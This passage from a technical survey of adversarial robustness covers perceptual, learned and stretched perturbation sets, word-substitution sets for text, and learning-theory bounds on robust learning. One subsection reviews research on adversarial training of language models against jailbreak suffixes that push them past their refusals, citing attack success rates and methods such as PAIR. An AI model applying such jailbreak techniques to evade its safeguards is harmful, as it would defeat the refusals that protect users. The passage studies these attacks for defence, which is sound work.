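Close to x, a perturbation δ changes φ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. The set therefore looks locally like the ellipsoid ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ε, which is long in directions that barely affect the network's layers and short in directions that affect them strongly. Further out, it need not be convex, and projecting onto it is expensive. One of the attacks in the paper does this approximately. The other replaces the projection with a penalty and maximises

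$$\max_{i \ne y}\,(z_i - z_y) \;-\; \lambda \max\left(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\right),$$

where z_i is the network's score for class i on x′. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows outside it. For testing, the attack adjusts λ until it finds a point inside the set. Training uses a faster version without this search or a final projection, so some of the training points lie outside the set.

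To check the distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". Even distances computed from a network with random weights predicted the answers better than ℓ2 distance did. But the study measured only whether people noticed a change, which doesn't show whether they would label the image differently. A set restricted to invisible changes excludes a visible brightness shift, even though the shift leaves the correct label unchanged.

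The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes the image's colours. "All four" is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all of the first four attacks. The last column gives accuracy under the penalty attack on the perceptual set.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
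|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own layers | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

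Perceptual training used none of the first four attacks, but it does at least as well against all four together as training on the worst of the four, which took about four times as long. It is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training, and the AlexNet version loses a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100, the version that uses its own layers kept 32.5% accuracy against five attacks together, while ℓ2 training kept 12.3% and ℓ∞ training 0.5%.

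Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that attacks people find about equally noticeable have very different ℓp norms but similar LPIPS distances. A moderate perceptual radius therefore covers many kinds of attack, while an ℓp ball would have to be huge to cover the same attacks.

The last column shows that these networks are far from robust over a perceptual set. The best score is 9.8%, no better than always giving the same answer, and on ImageNet-100 the best is 2.4%. Both scores come from perceptual training. Adversarial training on other attacks never exceeded 1.1%, so perceptual training improves accuracy under this attack, but not nearly enough to make the networks robust. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores come from AutoAttack, but the scores for the other two kinds of change each come from a single attack, so they are less certain. The perceptual set also depends on distances computed by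 a network, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that such distances are themselves open to adversarial attack.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Some harmless changes are hard to describe with any formula but easy to photograph, such as a room under different lamps. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the perturbation set from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. A generator g takes the original image and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and outputs an altered image. The set contains everything the generator can produce from a limited range of codes:

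$$\{g(z, x) : z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\ \|u\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The generator is trained as part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which also contains an encoder and a prior network. The encoder maps both images in a pair to a range of codes for the change between them. The prior network uses only the original image to predict the centre μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the likely codes. Training penalises errors in the generator's reconstruction of the altered image and differences between the encoder's codes and the prior network's prediction. As a result, codes for real changes tend to fall inside the ball.

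The inner maximisation is then simple again. PGD updates u instead of the pixels, using gradients backpropagated through the generator, and projects u back onto an ordinary ℓ2 ball.

Wong and Kolter prove that if training goes well enough, the learned set contains a close approximation of the real altered image, and that random samples from the set are close to that image on average. The set could still contain a few images that people would label differently, and an adversarial search could find them.

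On CIFAR-10, they learned a set from 12 kinds of image corruption, including blur and fog, at the highest severity. They also tested three kinds left out of training. The last two columns give accuracy under an attack on the codes at radii of 3.9 and 10.2, which cover half and three quarters of the codes for real corruptions.

| Training | Clean | Same corruptions | Unseen corruptions | Attack, 3.9 | Attack, 10.2 |
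|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on the learned set improves accuracy on unseen corruptions by almost five points over training on the corrupted images directly, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But training on random samples from the set helps nearly as much as training on attacks. Searching for the worst code helps mainly against other attacks on the codes, and those attacks use the same set the network trained on. The unseen corruptions are also fairly similar to the familiar ones, because Wong and Kolter took one from each of the same three categories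 (blur, weather and digital effects).

They also learned a perturbation set from about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and used it to train networks that label the material at each point of an image. At the largest radius, adversarial training on this set gave 35.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs. On real lighting changes, however, training on the photographs gave higher accuracy (45.2% compared with 41.7%). Anyone who expects only natural variation may therefore do better with real examples than with a learned set.

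### Stretched balls

Both methods need a second network or a new use of the first. A simpler way to change the shape is to stretch the ball, as Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, do with a matrix Ω:

$$\{\delta : \|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

If Ω is diagonal, each input value has its own radius, ε divided by its entry in the matrix. A non-diagonal Ω can also account for correlations between input values. For the ℓ2 norm, Erdemir and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose two input values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis length of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has a length of 4.47, although both changes have the same Euclidean length. The ellipsoid therefore allows much larger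 changes in the direction of the correlation than against it.

The method runs PGD to solve the inner maximisation and shrinks the perturbation whenever ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε. The result always lies within the ellipsoid, but it is generally not the nearest point in it, because shrinking preserves the perturbation's direction.

In their main test, a network classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless from 2,381 features. The attacks modify the program file while keeping it working, whereas training changes only the features. When the training perturbations had about the same average ℓ2 length, every stretched set defended better than the round ball. The best results usually came from a set chosen by an expert, which allows changes only to the features that this kind of attack can affect. An ellipsoid based on the covariance of harmless programs did nearly as well at most perturbation sizes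 and did not require knowing the attack in advance.

Some perturbation sets give larger radii to the features that predict the label best. On images this could be a mistake, because changing the most informative pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. But a malicious program remains malicious as long as it still does the same thing, so the network can safely learn to ignore large changes to the program's features that preserve its behaviour.

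Randomised smoothing can also prove robustness over stretched regions. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which can guarantee a constant label within a certain radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a general rule for converting these guarantees to noise that is stronger in some directions. If the noise in value i is σᵢ times as strong, the guarantee covers any perturbation δ whose vector of ratios δᵢ/σᵢ has a norm within the original radius. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) chooses the stretch separately for each test input to maximise the region's volume. Volume can exaggerate the improvement, because making the region around a CIFAR-10 image 1% longer in all 3,072 directions multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³.

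### A 2025 set that resembles a Voronoi cell

Muthukumar and colleagues use training examples of other classes to decide which directions are harmful. They choose 50 representative images from each class. For an input x and each representative x̃ of another class, they measure how far a perturbation moves x towards x̃, as a fraction of half the distance between them. The largest of these fractions, or zero if the perturbation moves x towards none of them, is the threat. With a threat limit t, the perturbation set is

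$$\left\{\delta : \langle \delta,\, \tilde x - x\rangle \le \tfrac{t}{2}\,\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 \ \text{ for every representative } \tilde x \text{ of another class}\right\}.$$

At t = 1, each inequality holds exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x as to x̃. The set is therefore the enlarged Euclidean Voronoi cell described earlier, which ignores examples of the same class. The only difference is that it uses representatives from across each class instead of the nearest ten. A smaller t shrinks the cell towards x. Because the set is convex, standard attacks need only a new projection step, and Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack this way.

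The set allows a lot of random noise because a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. On an image with 150,528 values, typically about 1/388 of the noise's length points towards a given representative. The set also works well for the brightness shift from the start of the section. If the values of x̃ exceed those of x by m on average, and the differences have standard deviation s, the inequality at t = 1 permits a shift of up to (m² + s²)/(2m), which is never less than s.

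Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the threat separates harmless changes from harmful ones on 5,000 ImageNet images. They used 150 combinations of corruption and severity as harmless changes, and differences between two images of different classes as harmful ones. A single limit on the threat excluded typical harmful changes and admitted most corruptions, about as well as a perceptual distance trained on human judgements. No limit on the ℓ∞ norm could do this. But replacing a whole photograph is an easy case to detect. The test does not include small edits that change the label, and many of these may still fall inside the set.

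A perturbation set does not have to cover every attack if the network can be retrained later. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses adversarial training to adapt a network as new kinds of attack appear.

### Why distance is different for text

A pixel can change by any amount, but a word can only give way to another word. No word lies a third of the way from "good" to "fine", so a gradient does not lead directly to a permitted change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) states the usual perturbation set as a list. For a sentence of N words w₁, …, w_N, it contains every sentence that keeps each word or replaces it with one from its synonym set S(wᵢ):

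$$\left\{\langle w_1', \dots, w_N'\rangle : w_i' \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\right\}.$$

A proof of robustness to synonym substitution must cover every sentence the substitutions can produce. If each of 20 words can stay the same or be replaced by one of eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible sentences, far too many to check one by one.

Language networks first convert each word into a vector, called its embedding, which allows continuous regions to be drawn around words, the simplest being a ball. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) counts all words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 as synonyms. In ordinary embeddings, words with opposite meanings can be close together because people use them in similar sentences, so the method first applies a correction that helps remove them from the neighbourhood. Without this correction, a ball can include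 a word that reverses the meaning and leave out a true synonym that is further away, which is the same fault balls have on images.

A convex hull follows the synonyms more closely. It contains all weighted averages of their embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) solves the inner maximisation by gradient ascent on the weights. Every valid choice of weights gives a point in the hull, so the search needs no projection, and the trainer does not have to recompute the hull's corners when the embeddings change during training. An extra term favours putting most of the weight on a few words, because an even mixture of five synonyms does not correspond to any actual word. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) instead draws random mixtures, with a setting that controls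 how close they are to single words.

Suppose a word has its embedding at (0, 0) and its only two synonyms are at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest ball centred on the word that contains both synonyms has an area of 12.6, and it also contains an antonym at (−1, 0). The convex hull of the three points is a triangle with an area of 1, and the smallest box with sides along the axes has an area of 2. Both exclude the antonym, but the box contains points outside the hull, such as (1.5, 0.8). In a 300-dimensional embedding, the hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions, while the ball has all 300.

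If a network gives the same label for every combination of points in the hulls, it also does so for every combination of synonyms, because each synonym is in its hull. The reverse does not hold, since a network can fail on a mixture that matches no real word. Adversarial training on hulls only searches for points where the network fails, so it does not prove robustness. A verifier that covered the hulls would prove robustness for every combination of the listed synonyms.

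Boxes are looser than hulls but make verification easier. *NLP Verification* (2024) represents a whole sentence as one point and draws boxes around versions made by changing characters, replacing words or rewriting the sentence. Unlike word-by-word sets, a box can therefore cover paraphrases with a different number of words. Boxes also suit interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each part of a network can take.

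A larger box contains more new paraphrases, so a proof covers more of what people will actually write, but the box is harder to verify and may include sentences of another class. *NLP Verification* argues that boxes built from changes that preserve meaning improve both sides of this trade-off. On a set of medical questions, the boxes around rewritten sentences had an average volume of 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸, nearly 600 times that of boxes around sentences with swapped characters. Such small volumes are normal in high dimensions, where even a cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of only 10⁻³⁰ if there are 30 dimensions. A proof covers exactly those sentences whose embeddings lie inside the box, so it may not cover a sentence with a similar meaning.

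### From short suffixes to long ones

Text also allows a direct test of whether training on small perturbations protects against large ones. Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests, and some attacks add a suffix of tokens (words or parts of words) to a request to make the model comply. The number of added tokens measures the size of the perturbation. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim that it is enough for the length of the training suffixes to grow with the square root of the length of the attack suffixes. If this is right, defending against suffixes four times as long requires training suffixes only twice as long.

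Their proof concerns a much simpler system. A transformer with one layer and linear attention receives N examples of a linear relationship, each an input of d numbers with the correct output, and must predict the output for a new input. The attacker adds M further examples and may move each of their inputs by up to a fixed ℓ2 radius. After training on M_train such examples, the model's worst-case error on M_test of them is at most of the order

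$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term is N² times the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, which is where the square root comes from. The proof assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, that the radius grows as √d, and that training starts from particular weights and continues forever. It also replaces the adversarial loss with an upper bound that has an exact solution.

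The bound is too loose to show that the model is useful. The full version of the theorem contains a term of twice the trace of Λ, the covariance matrix of the inputs. A model that always outputs zero has an error of half the trace, and no attack can change its output.

The exact solution also moves towards that constant answer as the training suffix grows. With ten uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, 100 examples and a radius of √10, the trained model predicts roughly 90% of the correct value without adversarial training, 52% after training on a suffix of 10, and 4% after training on a suffix of 100. In this setting, much of the robustness comes from ignoring the prompt. Training of real language models also includes ordinary instructions, which discourages ignoring the prompt.

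The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. An attack on a request succeeded if a judge model found any of ten responses harmful. When the test used the same attack method as training, the success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 in all five models.

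A positive correlation alone does not establish the square root, because other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length could also produce one. For a closer check, the table gives the share of 100 requests on which the attack succeeded against a larger model, Vicuna-13B.

| Training suffix | Test: 5 tokens | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
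| 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

If success depended on M_test/M_train, training on 20 tokens and testing on 80 should give the same result as training on 5 and testing on 20, but the measured rates are 6% and 30%. Under the square-root rule, training on 20 and testing on 80 should instead match training on 5 and testing on 5. The rate there is 11%, which is much closer to 6%, but one comparison cannot establish the exact relationship.

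This extension is better than any that adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10, where robustness at 8/255 mostly disappears by 16/255. However, a longer suffix adds more changes of the same size, whereas a larger radius makes each change bigger. If each added token counts as an ℓ2 change of √2, as Fu and colleagues suggest, M tokens make a total change of √(2M), so a 120-token suffix is only about 2.4 times as large a change as a 20-token one. The attack also ran for the same number of steps at every length, which may be too few to fully exploit a long suffix, so the true success rates at 120 tokens could be higher.

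Robustness transfers less predictably to other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates of four suffix attacks not used in training did not correlate significantly with the ratio, in some cases because the attacks almost never succeeded. On Mistral-7B, lengthening the training suffix from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate of one of these attacks from 8–13% to 12–22% across test lengths.

Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks that add no suffix, DeepInception and PAIR. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced DeepInception's success rate from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42%, but it was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

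## How wider neighbourhoods change the number of examples needed

Requiring a classifier to keep its label over a larger region can increase or decrease the number of training examples it needs. The classifier has to be right at more points, which can take more examples. But if the correct label stays the same across the larger region, each example also gives the label of more points, so fewer may be enough.

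The exponential gap between training balls and nearest neighbours came from comparing two particular learners on two flat plates. Learning theory covers much more general learners and data. Most of its results are upper bounds, which give a number of examples that is always enough.

### When a larger radius needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. In their Gaussian model of the data, an input has d values and belongs to one of two equally common classes. One class has mean θ, a vector whose entries are typically about 1 in size, and the other has mean −θ. Each value also has random noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). When d is large, this noise is much larger than the difference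 between the classes in any single value, but a classifier can still separate them by adding up weak evidence from all d values.

One training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the number n of examples needed grows with both the radius and the dimension. Leaving out constants,

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}\ \text{ is enough}, \qquad n \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \text{ is too few for any learner.}$$

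Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of examples by about four, once the radius is large enough for a single example to fail.

In an example with 10,000 values per input, extra training examples improve robustness by reducing noise in the classifier. Suppose every entry of θ is 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner stores one example of the first class as a template w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. For inputs of that class, w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the sign is almost always right. An attacker who moves every value by ε against the sign of w lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w, or about 40,700ε. A radius of 0.25 is therefore enough to cancel the average score. Most of that sum comes from noise in the template. Averaging 25 examples reduces the sum to about 11,700,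 so the attacker needs a radius of about 0.86.

No learning algorithm can avoid this limit, because a few examples give too little information about θ. If the entries of θ are random, the best estimate of each entry after n examples is typically about √n/d^(1/4) in size. An attacker whose radius exceeds the largest of these estimates can subtract the estimated class mean from the input. Inputs from the two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those n examples.

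The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In the MNIST-like problem that Shaeiri and colleagues solved, rounding each pixel undoes every change smaller than 0.5, so a learner that rounds first needs the same number of examples at a radius of 0.4 as it does without an attack. CIFAR-10 seems closer to the Gaussian case, since the network that Yang and colleagues trained was robust around far more training images than test images.

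### PAC learning and VC dimension

The more general results use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning framework. The learner has a class H of possible classifiers and receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. It succeeds if, with high probability, its error is at most α above the lowest error of any classifier in H. A bound on the number of examples must hold for every distribution.

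Suppose inputs are points on a line, and each classifier in H labels everything left of some threshold blue and everything else red. One of these classifiers is always right. The learner puts its threshold anywhere between the last blue example and the first red one. Its error can exceed α only if no example landed in the stretch of probability α just to the left of the true threshold, or in the one just to the right. With n examples, the chance of this is at most

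$$2(1-\alpha)^n.$$

For α = 5%, 72 examples bring it below 5%.

For other classes, the number of examples depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have v = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never make the left one red and the right one blue. Straight lines in the plane have v = 3, and linear classifiers in d dimensions have v = d + 1.

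Ignoring constants and the required confidence, v/α examples are enough if some classifier in H makes no errors. In the agnostic case, where every classifier in H makes some errors, v/α² examples are enough, which is 20 times as many when α = 5%.

### What a wider label tells the learner

The VC dimension v is the largest number of single points that H can label in every possible way. If labels hold throughout a ball around each input, the number of whole balls that H can label in every possible way is more relevant. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses the largest such number, which can never exceed v.

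Wider neighbourhoods can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier in H labels up to 50 separate intervals red. These classifiers can label 100 points in every possible way, so v = 100. But two balls can be given different labels only if they don't overlap. At a radius of 0.1, their centres must be more than 0.2 apart, so only five balls fit. At a radius of 0.2, only three fit. Requiring a single label across each ball rules out the rapidly alternating classifiers that made the class hard to learn.

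In the extreme case, the perturbation set is the whole input space. Every input then has the same label, and one example reveals it even if v is infinite.

But this reduction assumes that some classifier in the class is right throughout the balls. The class might not contain one, or the labels might not hold that far, as with the MNIST digits that people relabelled. Even when the assumption holds, turning the smaller count into a smaller training set is difficult, and the best general bound for robust learning gives a larger count.

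### Why exact robust learning is hard

In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that a learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension v with any known perturbation sets. The number of examples their method needs depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) state the bound as about v(v*)²/α in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*

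The dual dimension v* can be almost 2^(v+1). For v = 10 it can reach 2,047, so v(v*)² is about 42 million, compared with v = 10 for ordinary learning. This figure describes the worst case for the best known method, and it does not prove that any learner needs so many examples.

Montasser and his co-authors also proved that for some classes H, the learner must be improper, meaning that it returns a classifier from outside H. No method that returns only classifiers in H succeeds on these classes, however many examples it gets. This matters for adversarial training because it searches only among the networks of one architecture for the one with the lowest loss under attack.

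### Comparing with a slightly larger ball

Tolerant learning relaxes the benchmark. In the definition that Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced, the learner's classifier ĥ has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}_{\varepsilon}(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H}\, \mathrm{err}_{(1+\gamma)\varepsilon}(h) + \alpha,$$

where err at a given radius is the share of inputs on which an attacker with that radius can cause an error. The learner faces attacks at radius ε, but its competitors in H face attacks at (1+γ)ε. The argument for this is that nobody knows the right radius exactly, so there is little point in matching the best classifier at one arbitrary value.

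A large tolerance γ can allow the learner much more error. Addepalli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255, and its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the perturbation radius rose from 8/255 to 12/255. If the best classifier in the class lost accuracy at the same rate, γ = 0.5 would allow the learner 18 extra percentage points of error at 8/255, and γ = 0.1 would allow about four.

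### Perturb and smooth

With this relaxation, Ashtiani and colleagues could prove a guarantee for a simple method that resembles common practice:

1. Move each training example to a random point within (1+γ)ε of it, and keep its label.
2. Train an ordinary, non-robust learner on the moved examples.
3. To classify an input, take a majority vote of the resulting classifier over all points within γε of the input.

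Suppose the data consist of one blue point at −1.1 and one red point at 1.1, the classifiers are thresholds, ε = 1 and γ = 0.1. A threshold at zero is correct at radius 1.1, and any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is correct at radius 1. The moved blue examples are spread evenly between −2.2 and 0, so each has a 1 in 22 chance of falling within 0.1 of zero. After 65 blue examples, the chance that at least one falls there is about 95%, and the same holds for 65 red examples. If both happen, any threshold between the moved blue and red examples is correct throughout both balls of radius 1.

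Without tolerance, the method fails. If the points are at −1 and 1 and the radius is just under 1, the threshold must be almost exactly zero, and random examples almost never land close enough to locate it.

In higher dimensions, the same argument explains both why the method works and why it is expensive. Take a large ball of radius (1+γ)ε around an example. Wherever an attacker moves the input within ε, the small voting ball of radius γε lies inside the large one. It occupies a share of the large ball's volume equal to

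$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^{d} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{-d}.$$

In the worst case, all the mislabelled points in the large ball are together in one voting ball. The vote is still right if they make up at most a third of it. The ordinary learner in step 2 therefore has to reduce its error to about (1+1/γ)^(−d) times α/3, and the number of examples it needs grows by the inverse factor:

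$$n \approx \frac{v}{\alpha}\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{O(d)}.$$

The bound holds for any distance with a finite doubling dimension d. A space has doubling dimension d if 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. In the plane with the ℓ∞ distance, for example, balls are squares, and each splits into four squares of half the width, so d = 2. The O in the exponent allows for a constant factor multiplying d, and that factor is 1 in Euclidean space.

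This version also assumes that some classifier in H is correct throughout every ball of radius (1+γ)ε.

### Replacing the exponential factor

Ashtiani and colleagues used a more complicated method, based on compression, to remove both the exponential factor and the need for a perfect classifier. If a learner can rebuild its classifier from a small part of the training set, and that classifier is right on the rest, the learner is unlikely to have merely memorised the data. The learner needs fewer training examples in total when it can rebuild the classifier from fewer of them.

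The method trains a series of weak classifiers on points from the large balls, each time giving more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines them by majority vote. This technique is called boosting. The learner can rebuild each weak classifier from roughly v examples. Boosting reduces the combined error exponentially with the number of rounds, so an exponentially small error takes only about d·log(1+1/γ) rounds. The method then smooths the result with the same local vote as before. It needs about

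$$n \approx \frac{v\,d\,\log(1+1/\gamma)}{\alpha}$$

examples if a perfect classifier exists, and the same with α² in the agnostic case, again leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

With d = 10, the factors that multiply v/α are:

| Tolerance γ | Perturb and smooth, (1+1/γ)^d | Compression, d·log(1+1/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 59,049 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 |
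| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 46 |

The table makes compression look better than it is, because the constants are not small. The proof uses 18·log(2m/β) rounds for m examples, where β is 1 divided by three times the value in the middle column. With a million examples and γ = 0.1, this comes to 713 rounds instead of 24.

For images, d is the number of directions in which an attacker can move, not the dimension of the data manifold. An ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values, so at γ = 0.1 the perturb-and-smooth factor is about 10³¹⁹⁹ and the compression factor is about 7,400. The compression factor multiplies the network's VC dimension, which is typically at least as large as its number of weights. With a million weights and α = 5%, the formula gives more than 10¹¹ examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. These bounds show how the number of examples needed grows, but they cannot be used to predict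 how much data an actual network needs.

### Simpler learners under tolerance

Compression bears little resemblance to how people train classifiers. Adversarial training is closer to robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest errors under attack on the training set. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied when this simpler rule is enough.

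They first showed that it can fail even for linear classifiers if the perturbation sets can have arbitrary shapes. For any number m of training examples, they construct 3m points and their perturbation sets so that every linear classifier in the class is vulnerable on at least m of the points, but for every choice of m points, some classifier is robust on the other 2m. The data come from only 2m of the points, and the learner sees at most m of those, so it cannot determine which m points never occur in the data and can be left vulnerable without adding error. With probability at least 1/7, its error under attack is above 1/8, although some classifier in the class has no error under attack.

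These perturbation sets are elaborate constructions that no real attacker would have. For ordinary balls of fixed radius, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina and colleagues that robust learning of linear classifiers takes about d/α² examples, the same as ordinary learning. This is compatible with the Gaussian result of Schmidt and colleagues because the PAC bound covers the hardest distribution for each task, while the Gaussian model is a distribution on which ordinary learning is extremely easy.

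Tolerance makes the simple rule work again for regular classes, in which every point lies inside some ball that has a single label. This excludes classifiers that single out isolated points or infinitely thin lines. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure tolerance as a distance s instead of as a fraction of the radius, and require the competitors to be robust up to a distance s beyond each perturbation set. If D is the largest diameter of any of these sets, the rule needs about

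$$\frac{v\,d\,\log(dD/\alpha s)}{\alpha^2}$$

examples. Compared with compression, this version works for perturbation sets of any shape and returns a classifier from H. In exchange, it needs the class to be regular.

The learner also needs a way to find the worst point in each set. If it can only draw random points, it may need about (D/s)^d of them, which is roughly 10¹³ when d = 10 and s is a twentieth of the diameter D.

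Ashtiani and colleagues removed the regularity condition in their 2025 paper. Their learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation at radius (1+γ)ε and then applies the local majority vote. For Euclidean balls, it needs about

$$\frac{v\left(\log v + d\log(1+1/\gamma)\right)}{\alpha}$$

examples when a perfect classifier exists. The proof replaces each ball with a finite set of points that hits every sizeable mislabelled region, but the learner itself never has to construct that set. For the agnostic case, they use a slightly different learner that minimises errors on a grid and gives every other point the label of its nearest grid point.

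The final vote cannot be left out in general, because the same paper constructs a class with v = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance and Euclidean balls. The vote moves the decision boundary only slightly, so Ashtiani and colleagues call the method "almost proper".

Of these learners, this one most closely resembles adversarial training at a radius slightly larger than the target, followed by smoothing. But the theorem assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors under the worst attack. PGD training isn't guaranteed to find either the worst attack or the best classifier against it, and at large radii it sometimes fails to make progress.

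### Examples in an arbitrary order

All of these results assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) drops this assumption. In its setting, inputs arrive one at a time in any order, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it.

Without a relaxed benchmark, even thresholds on a line are impossible to learn this way. The adversary can pick the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still be, call the prediction wrong, and repeat this forever in the half that remains. Suppose the learner only has to compete with thresholds that are correct within a distance s of every input. Points very close to the boundary then count against the competitor too, so endless halving no longer gives the adversary an advantage.

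Over T rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best robust competitor by at most

$$\sqrt{T\,v\,\log\left(\frac{e\,C(s)}{v}\right)},$$

where C(s) is the number of balls of radius s that cover the input space. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with s = 0.01, 50 balls are enough, and the bound over 100,000 rounds is about 700 extra mistakes. Reducing s to 0.0001 raises it only to about 980.

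The learner here is judged only on unaltered inputs, and robustness appears only in the benchmark. The result therefore shows that labels that cover wide neighbourhoods can make ordinary prediction easier, but it does not produce a robust classifier.

### Asking about points near the examples

A learner might need fewer examples if it could query the space around each one. Gourdeau and colleagues studied this for n-bit inputs, where an attacker may flip up to b bits. Their definition of robustness requires the classifier to give the true label at every point the attacker can reach, even where that label differs from the original input's, so an invariance error counts as an error. Adversarial training instead requires the original label throughout the ball.

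They consider two kinds of question:

- **Local membership query.** The learner picks a point near a training example and asks for its true label.
- **Local equivalence query.** The learner proposes a classifier and asks whether it agrees with the truth everywhere within a given distance of a training example. If it does not, the answer includes a point where the two differ.

Equivalence queries are useless for some problems if their radius is smaller than the attacker's. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with monotone conjunctions, which are rules that return yes only when every bit in a given set is 1. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, but queries reach only two flips away. One rule requires the first three bits to be 1, and another requires the first four. If every training example is all zeros, both rules return no at every point the learner can ask about. But an attacker who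 flips the first three bits reaches a point where the rules give different answers. More data or queries won't help the learner tell which rule is true, so it has to guess.

The same argument applies to any class containing two rules that agree near some point but differ elsewhere. It shows exactly why robustness can fail beyond the training radius, because nothing learned inside that radius determines the labels outside it. A real distribution may be easier to learn from than one that puts all its data on a single point, but no guarantee can hold for every distribution.

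When the two radii are equal, conjunctions become easy to learn, even when the rule may also require some bits to be 0:

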